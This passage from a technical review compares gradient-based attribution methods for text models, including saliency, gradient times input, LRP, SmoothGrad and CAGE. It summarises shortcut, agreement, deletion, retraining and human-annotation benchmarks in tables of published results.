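| Quasi-LSTM | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Random word | 0.19–0.22 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Gradient times input did better than saliency in every comparison. On the Yelp reviews, saliency was no better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the norm fails because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. This is a serious weakness in hybrid documents, which usually contain strong evidence for several classes. A glowing sentence may get a high saliency score even when the network classifies the whole document as negative.

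On the convolutional network, gradient times input and LRP gave almost identical results (both 0.89 on newsgroups and 0.86 on reviews), as expected from the proof for networks with ReLU and max-pooling. On the recurrent networks, which use other activation functions and multiply signals together, LRP scored higher throughout, with 0.79 to 0.85 on newsgroups and 0.84 to 0.92 on reviews.

In the agreement test, always choosing the word just before the verb would find the subject about two-thirds of the time. Saliency did worse than this rule on all four networks, and gradient times input beat it only on the GRU and the LSTM.

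Wrong predictions are a stricter test, because the scores must explain the network's error instead of the correct grammar. When a network predicted the wrong grammatical number, Poerner and colleagues expected the highest-scoring word to be a noun with the predicted number. It was such a noun in 34% to 46% of cases for gradient times input, 9% to 19% for saliency, and 12% to 13% for random choice.

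### Agreement in larger language models

Ding and Koehn extended the agreement test to larger models trained to predict the next word, including a 16-layer transformer and a three-layer LSTM. They also added a pronoun test, in which the relevant noun is the one whose gender matches the pronoun's. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a prediction of "she" should depend more on "bride" than on "son".

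A next-word prediction depends on more than grammar. In "At the polling station people", the plural "people" makes "vote" more likely than "votes", and "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with a new one that predicts only number or gender, and kept the rest of the weights. This makes it clearer which nouns are relevant, but the scores then apply to the modified model, which no longer predicts the next word.

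A method passes if the noun it scores highest agrees with the prediction. The table compares gradient times input with the same product computed from SmoothGrad's averaged gradient.

| Test | Transformer, gradient times input | Transformer, SmoothGrad | LSTM, gradient times input | LSTM, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, newspaper sentences | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Verb number, constructed sentences | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
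| Pronoun gender, long documents | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Pronoun gender, constructed sentences | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The constructed sentences contain one noun of each kind, so guessing would pass half the time. On the LSTM, gradient times input did worse than guessing, so it tended to favour the wrong noun. On the transformer, it did better than guessing but much worse than SmoothGrad.

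Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through the many steps of a recurrent network, which might explain why the transformer did better on long documents. Fading cannot be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad's gradients pass back through just as many steps, yet averaging them raised the LSTM's result on constructed sentences from 0.30 to 0.95. A more likely cause is that the gradient at one exact input is erratic, while its average over nearby inputs is more stable.

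### Why the tests favour different methods

The most striking difference between the tests is in saliency with the L2 norm, which was almost perfect on BERT in the shortcut test but did badly on the hybrid documents. This is partly because a planted token overrides everything else in the text, leaving little strong evidence for the opposite class that the norm could highlight by mistake, while the hybrid documents contain plenty. Architecture also matters, since on the LSTM the norm found only about half of the planted pairs.

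On LSTMs, gradient times input ranges from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The nearly perfect results came from networks with one hidden unit and from tests with single planted tokens. In the agreement tests, the method did well on Poerner and colleagues' LSTM, which had 50 hidden units, and poorly on the much larger language model. Size may not be the only cause, because the two tests use different pass criteria. Still, Ding and Koehn warn that results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

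None of these studies tested guided backpropagation. On BERT, standard software for guided backpropagation would return the plain gradient, so the L2 norm would probably find planted tokens just as well, but this would not test the guided rule. A fairer test would use a ReLU network and a cue that works by cancelling another word, since guided backpropagation is most likely to miss such cues.

### Limits of a known answer

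Planted tokens are easier to find than the cues that models pick up from real text. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) show this in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* with saliency on BERT, again using the L2 norm. They grouped texts by their highest-scoring words. With a planted pair of tokens, one group contained exactly the 227 texts that had the pair.

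They then looked for a natural shortcut in IMDB, where some reviewers write a rating such as "3/10" in the text. Of 2,500 reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 contained a rating. The best group consisted almost entirely of reviews with ratings but included only half of the 245. In most of the others, at most one digit was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Saliency may have missed the rating in those reviews, or BERT may have relied on other words. Without a planted rule, there is no way to tell which from the scores alone.

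Planted tokens might also score highly because they are new to the model. Layer normalisation gives larger gradients to tokens with short embedding vectors, so a new token with a short embedding would get high saliency even where it had no effect on the label. Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on texts where the shortcut applied, so they could not rule this out. The result with the 227 texts is weak evidence against it, because the dataset also included texts with a lone special token that did not determine the label, and these were not grouped with the 227.

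It is also harder to establish what the model uses in the case of the token-in-context shortcut. Every text in its special test set contains the additional token that the rule requires, so a model that looked only for #0 or #1 could still get every answer right. The training texts with a lone token discourage this, but the accuracy check does not rule it out. In *EXACT*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may use only part of the available cue, and that an explanation showing just that part would be equally correct. A method could then lose points for correctly leaving out a token that the model ignored.

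The decisive words are even less certain in natural text. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, so a word from the "correct" part of a hybrid document may be evidence for the other class. Tests based on verb agreement have a similar problem, because grammar determines which noun the verb should agree with, but a model may use other words to predict the verb. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history", where "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural. If a model relied on "few" to predict "are" correctly, a heat-map that faithfully highlighted "few" would fail the test.

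## Deletion tests and comparison with human annotation

Most text contains no planted rule, so researchers do not know in advance which words decide a model's output. They usually rely on deletion tests or comparison with human annotation instead. Atanasova and colleagues used both on the same models, and the results do not always agree.

### Three tasks, three architectures, five properties

The study uses three datasets in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. In e-SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two tasks are to judge the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets.

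| Dataset | Test texts | Average tokens per text | Average marked tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 9,824 | 27.4 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews | 199 | 834.9 | 56.2 |
| Tweets | 2,748 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

For each dataset, the study trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT, each with five random seeds, and kept five untrained copies of each model. It scored the words in the test texts with saliency, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, reducing each word's vector to a single score with the mean and, separately, with the L2 norm. It compared these with three methods that alter the input: occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling, which averages a word's effect over many random combinations of the other words.

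They measured five properties of each method:

- Human agreement: whether the highest-scoring words are the ones annotators marked.
- Confidence indication: how well the differences between a text's scores for different classes predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness: the result of a deletion test.
- Rationale consistency: whether two models with similar internal activations for a text also give it similar scores.
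- Dataset consistency: whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model also get similar scores.

They scaled all five to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A gradient method had the best or second-best average in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are the best for all three tasks and all three kinds of model, though LIME had the best average in two of the nine combinations.

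An average of five properties can hide a failure in one of them. For BERT on film reviews, saliency with the L2 norm had the highest average of all the methods (0.687), even though masking the words it ranked highest hurt the model no more than masking random words.

### The deletion scores

For the deletion test, they replaced the top-scoring 10% of tokens with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. At each step they computed the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. They then measured the area under the curve of F1 against the share of tokens masked. If the scores rank the decisive words first, F1 falls early, so a lower area is better. Random scores gave areas of 56.05 on e-SNLI, 49.26 on film reviews and 56.45 on tweets.

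| Model and dataset | Saliency, mean | Saliency, L2 | Gradient times input, mean | Gradient times input, L2 | Guided backprop., mean | Guided backprop., L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 37.98 | 38.01 | 56.98 | 37.05 | 53.43 | 38.01 |
| BERT, reviews | 49.32 | 49.05 | 64.47 | 50.22 | 67.68 | 49.47 |
| BERT, tweets | 39.20 | 39.29 | 55.52 | 37.04 | 57.56 | 39.26 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 34.26 | 34.16 | 47.06 | 31.55 | 47.68 | 34.16 |
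| CNN, reviews | 49.61 | 49.04 | 62.05 | 49.20 | 67.03 | 49.80 |
| CNN, tweets | 35.70 | 35.67 | 64.45 | 35.86 | 44.93 | 35.60 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 38.29 | 38.26 | 49.52 | 37.95 | 44.48 | 38.17 |
| LSTM, reviews | 35.98 | 36.22 | 43.57 | 36.03 | 46.00 | 35.87 |
| LSTM, tweets | 37.20 | 37.23 | 48.71 | 36.75 | 43.72 | 37.21 |

On the short texts, the L2 norm of any of the three methods did far better than random scores. On the long reviews, it did no better than random scores with BERT or the CNN. The test is too coarse to show why. In a review of average length, the first step masks about 80 tokens, or about 50 for BERT, which reads at most 512. That is roughly as many as the annotators marked in the whole review, so the result hardly depends on whether a method ranks a decisive word first or fortieth. The five BERT copies' scores on reviews also had a standard deviation of about 9 points,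 which could hide a sizeable real difference.

Aggregation affected the scores more than the attribution method did. For BERT on e-SNLI, gradient times input scored 37.05 with the L2 norm, the best result for that model and dataset, and 56.98 with the mean, slightly worse than random.

### Why two of the methods coincide

With the L2 norm, saliency and guided backpropagation have almost the same deletion score in every row. On e-SNLI, both score 38.01 for BERT and 34.16 for the CNN. The largest gap is 0.76, on film reviews, where the CNN copies' scores have a standard deviation of more than 5 points. On e-SNLI, the two methods' scores for agreement with annotators are also identical to three decimal places for all three architectures.

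Captum's documented behaviour would explain this, because its guided backpropagation returns the plain gradient if the model has no ReLU modules. BERT uses GELU, and the LSTM as Atanasova and colleagues describe it has no ReLU. The CNN has one between its filters and the layer that produces the logits. There, the guided rule should remove the signal of every filter that counts against the class, which would normally change the scores. But if the programmers applied this ReLU as a function call rather than a module, Captum would leave the gradient unchanged there too.

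This is an inference from the published scores, and it assumes the experiments used Captum, as the method names suggest. If it is correct, the benchmark compared saliency with itself, and its good results for guided backpropagation provide no evidence about the guided rule.

The columns for the mean support the inference. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging many values smooths out the differences between tokens, but the mean did not harm saliency, which has just as many entries to average. Captum's saliency returns absolute values by default, so its entries cannot cancel as the signed values from the other two methods can. For BERT on e-SNLI, the same gradient would then give 37.98 as a mean of absolute values and 53.43 as a signed mean.

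The poor results of gradient times input need a further explanation, because its signed mean ranks tokens in the same order as the dot product of gradient and embedding. BERT's first layer normalisation makes that dot product unreliable and may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain the poor results on the CNN, which has no such layer.

The methods that alter the input also keep the sign, and they did poorly too. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling scored between 61 and 66 on tweets with the CNN, and the mean of gradient times input scored 64.45, all worse than random. Yet all four methods were much better than random scores at identifying the words that annotators had marked, with agreement of 0.74 to 0.79 compared with 0.57.

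This combination is strange because masking the words that most support the correct label should reduce a model's performance more than masking random words. The mask token may have had an odd effect on the model, or the test may have ranked signed scores in an unintended way. Whatever the cause, the best deletion scores all came from methods that apparently ignore the sign. The study therefore cannot separate the advantage of using gradients from the advantage of dropping signs, which weakens its conclusion in favour of gradient methods.

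### Comparing scores between models

Atanasova and colleagues also report that seven of nine methods were most faithful on the CNN, and suggest that its simple architecture makes it easier to explain. But the area under the curve depends on how well the model did before masking, when the CNN had an F1 score of 0.768 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.892 for BERT.

An untrained network scores 0.167 on e-SNLI, about what a model gets by giving every pair of sentences the same verdict. By a rough calculation, if performance dropped to that level at the first step, the area would be 20.3 for BERT and 19.7 for the CNN. If performance stayed at its starting level until every word was masked, the area would be 85.6 for BERT and 73.8 for the CNN. Saliency's scores of 38.01 for BERT and 34.16 for the CNN are both 27% of the way from the model's lower figure to its higher one, so the CNN's apparent advantage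 disappears. For gradient times input, the CNN keeps a smaller advantage, at 22% compared with 26% for BERT.

The LSTM's scores on film reviews, about 36, are even less comparable. This LSTM reached an F1 score of only 0.567 on unmasked reviews, against 0.856 for BERT, and a model that starts so low has a small area under its curve, and so a good score, whichever words are masked first. The published results give one random score per dataset instead of one per model, so they do not show whether saliency helped here.

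### Masked text is unlike training text

Deletion produces unnatural inputs, so a fall in performance is hard to interpret. The model may simply be responding unpredictably to unfamiliar text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject one version of this objection. They argue that, for a given trained model, the change to the text must have caused the drop because nothing else changed. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on things people do not expect an explanation to reflect.

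They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, and the importance of every word is measured against the model's response to that token. Because the model never saw a lone mask token during this training, its response depends largely on its random starting weights and other training settings, not on anything it learned about sentiment.

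The result also depends on how a word is deleted. In the film classifier, removing "moment" from "never a dull moment" raises the positive logit by 0.60, because the average then covers only three words. Replacing its embedding with zeros instead lowers the logit by 0.10, because the average still divides by four. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of deleting random words. On film-review sentences, BERT lost up to 10.45 more points of accuracy when zero embeddings replaced the words than when mask tokens did.

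Atanasova and colleagues set tokens to zero to compute occlusion but used mask tokens in the deletion test, and this mismatch may also have affected their comparison. For BERT on e-SNLI, occlusion scored 55.24, hardly better than random, although it directly measures the effect of deleting a word. Gradient times input has the same mismatch because it estimates the effect of replacing a word's embedding with zero.

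To remedy this, Hase and colleagues propose showing the model incomplete texts during training. For every training text, they added a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts and almost removed the differences between ways of deleting words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points.

The remedy also changed the results of deletion tests. The table shows comprehensiveness, the drop after deletion, for two of their datasets. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the test itself.

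| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | Training with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ, random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |

After the extra training, LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrank from 48 to 32 points on SNLI and from 35 to 24 points on BoolQ. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore account for only part of the original lead. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training produces a different model, which may rely on different words.

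Hase and colleagues also tested the plain gradient, and it did much worse than the other methods. But they summed its signed entries, so their result is evidence against that way of combining them and does not conflict with the good deletion scores for the L2 norm.

### Confidence in nonsense

Some deletion tests instead keep only the highest-scoring words, and the explanation counts as good if the model stays confident. As Atanasova and colleagues note, Feng and colleagues reported in 2018 that models can remain confident after losing most of their input, even when the few remaining words look like nonsense to a person.

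Deleting every word except "never" from "never a dull moment" changes the average embedding to (4.0, 0.0) and raises the film classifier's probability of a positive verdict from 0.92 to 0.998. "Never" does matter to this classifier, but the higher probability doesn't reflect that the full review also contains "dull", which "never" cancels.

Hase and colleagues found that trained models can become more confident in their original answer when part of the text is removed. They searched for small sets of words that keep the model confident. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about documents, the search kept the question and at most half of the document, and the model's confidence rose by an average of 20.8 percentage points. Because the search selected for high confidence, the result shows that such fragments exist but not that a typical fragment has this effect.

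Training on incomplete texts did not always stop models from being more confident in the selected fragments than in the full texts. On SNLI, ordinary models were on average 1.7 points more confident in the fragments, while models trained on incomplete texts were 14.2 points less confident in the fragments than in the full texts. On Evidence Inference, the rise in confidence stayed almost the same, at 20.3 points. A rise does not always mean the model is defective, since some documents may contain misleading or distracting passages that the model does better without.

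The result is relevant to saliency and gradient times input because a deletion test evaluates words by their effect on the model's output. A set of words can pass the test by producing high confidence without showing how the model combined those words with the rest of the text.

### Retraining after each deletion

Another way to make masked text familiar is to train a new model on it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter masks the highest-scoring parts of every training and test example, trains a new model, and compares its performance with that of a model retrained after random masking.

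Retraining creates a problem when a text contains the same evidence twice. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original model relied on "great", a test that followed correct scores would mask that word first. The retrained model could then learn to use "liked" and do just as well, which would make the correct scores look useless.

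Recursive ROAR computes new scores from the retrained model after each step and uses them to choose which words to mask next. For example, if "great" has been masked and the retrained model relies on "liked", faithful scores should rank "liked" highest. In a test on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which contained the same information about the answer, Recursive ROAR gave the same result as the correct order of removal, and the original ROAR did worse.

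Each test is summarised by a single score that corrects for the model's range. The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the area between the random curve and the model's performance with everything masked. A score of 100 means that performance drops to the fully masked level at once, 0 means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse than random.

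Gradients are computed with respect to one-hot vectors, as in the work of Denil and colleagues. Saliency is the L2 norm of this gradient over the whole vocabulary, so it measures how strongly the output would respond to any word in that position. Gradient times input keeps only the entry for the actual word, which gives the usual dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to it. The models are RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention.

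| Dataset | LSTM, saliency | LSTM, gradient times input | RoBERTa, saliency | RoBERTa, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (hospital records) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 8.8 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.1 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 7.6 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 18.6 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 18.7 | −10.7 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
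| bAbI-1 (artificial puzzles) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial puzzles) | 66.3 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial puzzles) | 73.0 | 53.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 |

On RoBERTa, saliency scored higher than gradient times input on all eight datasets, and on five of them the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On the LSTM, gradient times input scored much higher than saliency on the two sentiment datasets but lower on several others, and on SNLI it did worse than random. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, because faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

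The tests with planted shortcuts also favoured saliency on BERT and, in most cases, gradient times input on the LSTM. The two kinds of test have different weaknesses, so their agreement on transformers is fairly strong evidence that saliency works better there than the signed dot product.

The film-review results also qualify the failure found by Atanasova and colleagues. With RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, which averaged 181 tokens, both methods clearly beat random scores. This test used shorter texts. It also recomputed the scores after each step, which matters when a reviewer repeats the verdict.

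Retraining has a side effect that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The scores explain the correct label, so masking removes "bad" from negative reviews but not from positive ones. In the next round, the retrained model can use the remaining occurrences of "bad" to identify positive reviews. Performance can then rise as more words are masked. It did so slightly for RoBERTa on bAbI-3 when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

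A more basic limit is that retraining replaces the model under study at every step. The result describes what tends to happen when someone trains this architecture on this task, so it cannot show whether one particular model's heat-map is faithful, which is usually what a user wants to know. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because every point on the curve needs newly trained models and new scores for the whole dataset.

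### Models trained to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated training by fine-tuning the model once to handle masked text. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact and mask random tokens in the other half, with the share of masked tokens varying by text from 0% to 100%. The same model can then be used for deletion tests at any level of masking.

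This resembles the remedy of Hase and colleagues, but adds a check on whether masking has become familiar to the model. The check records the model's internal activations on validation texts with random masking, then tests statistically whether the texts masked during the deletion test produce unusual activations. Unusual activations would be a clear warning that the masked texts are still unfamiliar, though their absence does not prove that the texts are familiar.

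"Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models" (Madsen et al., 2024) fine-tunes two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, masking some of the training inputs so that the masked text used in deletion tests is familiar to the model. This did not reduce performance on unmasked text. The paper then compares nine attribution methods. Occlusion-based methods were generally more faithful than gradient methods, although some gradient methods also became more faithful on models trained this way.

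This reverses the ranking of Atanasova and colleagues, in which occlusion was among the worst methods. The model's familiarity with masks is a plausible reason for the change, since occlusion cannot work well if the model responds erratically to a masked word. But the new test also suits occlusion unusually well, because both measure what happens when a mask token replaces a word. One of the methods tested even searches for the masking order that scores best on the deletion test.

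Whether this advantage is fair depends on whether the user wants to know the effect of removing a word or of slightly changing its embedding.

Fine-tuning with masks also does not help explain an existing model. Faithfulness is measured on the fine-tuned model, and an ordinary model of the same architecture may behave differently.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also distinguish signed from absolute versions of each method and complain that published work often doesn't state which it used, so readers have to look in the code. The unexplained columns for the mean in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues show how much can depend on this detail.

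### Agreement with annotators

To measure agreement with human annotations, Atanasova and colleagues computed the average precision for each text and took the mean over the dataset. Suppose annotators marked "never" and "dull" in "never a dull moment", and a method ranks the words as "dull", "moment", "never", "a". The first marked word is in first place, so precision there is 1. The second is in third place, where two of the top three words are marked, so precision there is 2/3. The average precision for this text is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

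The table gives the results for e-SNLI, where random scores reached 0.297.

| Method | BERT, trained | BERT, untrained | CNN, trained | CNN, untrained | LSTM, trained | LSTM, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 | 0.615 | 0.255 | 0.600 | 0.339 | 0.502 | 0.410 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.580 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 0.389 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.280 | 0.435 | 0.294 | 0.364 | 0.349 |

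Training raised agreement in every column, most of all for BERT. But saliency on an untrained LSTM reached 0.410, well above random scores and above gradient times input with the mean on a trained BERT. An untrained network has learned nothing about the task, so this agreement must come from something else. One possibility is that an untrained LSTM responds most strongly to words near the ends of its input and that annotators marked more words there.

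On film reviews, saliency with the L2 norm agreed with annotators about as well for the trained LSTM (0.108) as for the untrained one (0.106), and random scores agreed less (0.079). The trained LSTM had barely learned the task, but the comparison shows why random scores alone are too low a baseline. A study that reports agreement with annotators should also report it for an untrained model.

Agreement with human annotations measures only plausibility, even when it is far above both baselines, because the annotators never saw the models and every model was compared against the same annotations. Atanasova and colleagues say that high agreement does not necessarily mean the scores explain a model's predictions. They include the measure because they assume that users find such explanations easier to understand.

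In their results for BERT on film reviews, saliency with the L2 norm reached an agreement of 0.188, more than twice the 0.079 of random scores. In the deletion test on the same reviews, it did no better than random. A reader would find the highlighted words sensible, but the test gives no evidence that BERT depended on them more than on other words.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the model may reason differently from people or the method may explain the model badly. The LSTM classified e-SNLI slightly better than the CNN, but its saliency scores matched the human annotations less well. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's internal representations may be less in line with human reasoning. Another possibility is that saliency describes the LSTM less accurately than it describes the CNN.

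Atanasova and colleagues computed scores for the correct label, even when the model had predicted a different one. This allows the scores to be compared with human annotations, since the annotators also justified the correct label. But when the prediction is wrong, the scores explain a class the model did not predict, so high agreement with the annotators does not show why the model made the error.

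A model may predict the correct label for a reason that annotators would never mark. Madsen and colleagues note that in tasks with paired texts, such as SNLI, one text alone can give a clue to the label. If a model relies on such a clue, scores that faithfully reveal this could be rated poorly because they disagree with human annotations.

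## Evidence from models that generate text

A language model that writes an answer produces a new output for every token, whereas a classifier produces one output per text. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Using attribution scores with these models means deciding how to combine the scores of many outputs and how to treat text that the model wrote itself, questions that don't arise for a classifier.

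### One row of scores per generated token

After choosing a token, the model adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Saliency and gradient times input work at each step as they do for a classifier, so every generated token has its own set of scores, one for each token before it. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 50, the first generated token has 100 scores and the last has 149, for a total of 6,225 across the answer.

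The number of scores grows as the model writes because its earlier output becomes input. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 apples, buys 4 and gives away 2, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5". When scores are computed for the final "5", the highest may fall on the "7" and "2" in the model's working. These scores could be faithful, but they would not show that the answer also depends on the 3 and 4 in the prompt.

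Backpropagation cannot trace the "7" back to the numbers that produced it because choosing a token is a discrete step. A slight change in the logits usually leaves the same token ranked highest, so the backward pass treats the "7" as fixed text.

The simplest way to explain a whole answer is to add up each prompt token's scores over all the generation steps. For gradient times input, this total has a clear meaning because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the software differentiates log-probabilities, the total explains the log-probability of the whole answer, and one backward pass can compute it. L2 norms don't add up this way, because a word that raises one output and lowers another gets a high norm for both.

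Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this sum covers only the direct influence of the prompt. Their method, CAGE, also follows influence through the generated tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales each generated token's scores to add up to 1. Here is a small example with illustrative numbers:

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | First generated token |
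|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for first generated token | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Scores for second generated token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The two prompt tokens have equal direct influence on the second generated token. CAGE adds their indirect influence through the first generated token, which gives prompt token 1 a score of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.70 and prompt token 2 a score of 0.30. For longer answers, it adds up the influence along all such routes. If A is the square matrix of rescaled scores for all tokens and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + ⋯.

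Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured how many of the original sentences received a reasonable share of the score. CAGE improved this measure by an average of 40% across five underlying attribution methods. They did not test CAGE with saliency or gradient times input. The closest method they used was integrated gradients, which CAGE improved by only about 4% on average. For two of the four models, the results with integrated gradients were slightly worse with CAGE than without it.

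In deletion tests, CAGE beat the simple sum in every comparison, including those with integrated gradients. Following influence through earlier output therefore seems worthwhile, but it cannot correct errors in the scores it starts from.

### Why this token and not another

When a model predicts "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a word's high score may only mean that it makes any verb likely, without favouring "are" over "is". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining the difference between two logits instead:

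contrastive output = logit of the produced token − logit of an alternative

For gradient times input, the contrastive score is the difference between the two ordinary scores. With illustrative numbers:

| Word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| companies | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| wanting | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Europe | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The ordinary scores for "are" rank "wanting" second. The contrastive scores show that "wanting" has no effect on the choice between the two verbs and that "Europe" favours "is". Contrastive saliency must be computed as the norm of the difference between the two gradients, which is not the same as the difference between their norms. If a word's gradients for the two logits are (3, 0) and (0, 3), both norms are 3 and their difference is 0, but the contrastive gradient is (3, −3), with a norm of 4.24.

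Someone investigating an error usually wants to know why the model predicted one token rather than another, and the contrastive output is better suited to that question. The answer depends on which alternative is used. Comparing "are" with "were" would test what affects the choice of tense, and different words might score highest.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied contrasts to errors on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. They located the first wrong token in each answer and looked for an alternative that would have let the model continue correctly. They required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. These criteria gave usable pairs for 41% of the failures in mathematics but only 17% to 21% on the other benchmarks, so the findings leave out most failures.

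The scores came from AttnLRP, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against writing the comma, but the word's score did not reflect this. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word had a clearly negative score.

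On three benchmarks, Tan and colleagues judged that input scores alone were enough to explain most of the failures they analysed. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the model's layers. They knew the right answer when they inspected the heat-maps, so their judgements come close to measuring plausibility. Their masking test is better evidence of faithfulness, because hiding an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model stop choosing the wrong token.

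They also found that scores across the prompt and the answer generated so far became more negative in larger models that corrected the error. They take this as evidence of genuine improvement, but part of the shift may follow from the correction itself. If scores roughly add up to the contrastive output, their total must fall when that output falls, whatever the reason for the correction.

### Comparing methods on equal amounts of text

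Deletion tests can also be unfair to methods whose scores are low on average. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a test that treats each score as a probability. In one version, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding; otherwise, zeros replace it. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text.

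On IMDb film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 21 for saliency and 19 for gradient times input. Random scores also got the best result, 0.132, compared with 0.087 for saliency and 0.086 for gradient times input.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a set target. If the four words of "never a dull moment" score 0.81, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.09, the average is 0.35. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The words are still ranked in the same order, but the test now keeps half of them on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

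The next table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. "Keep" measures how well the high-scoring words alone preserve the model's output, and "remove" measures how much the output changes without them. Higher values are better for both. The first three datasets are for classification. In the last two, the model answers questions about stories or writes biographies.

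| Dataset | Keep, saliency | Keep, gradient times input | Keep, random | Remove, saliency | Remove, gradient times input | Remove, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.704 | 0.698 | 0.707 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| SST-2 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.308 |
| BoolQ | 0.537 | 0.523 | 0.427 | 0.489 | 0.464 | 0.496 |
| TellMeWhy | 0.642 | 0.632 | 0.451 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.383 |
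| WikiBio | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.369 | 0.571 | 0.562 | 0.514 |

Both methods clearly beat random scores on the two writing tasks. On the classification tasks, removing the words that the methods scored highly changed the output less than removing random words did. Results were similarly mixed on two smaller models, from the Llama and Mistral families. Both methods beat random scores on average at preserving the output, but on one of these models they were slightly worse than random at changing it.

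The methods also beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. This matters because people usually look at the few darkest words in a heatmap. Huang and Chan leave open whether the model needs more context to do the task or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

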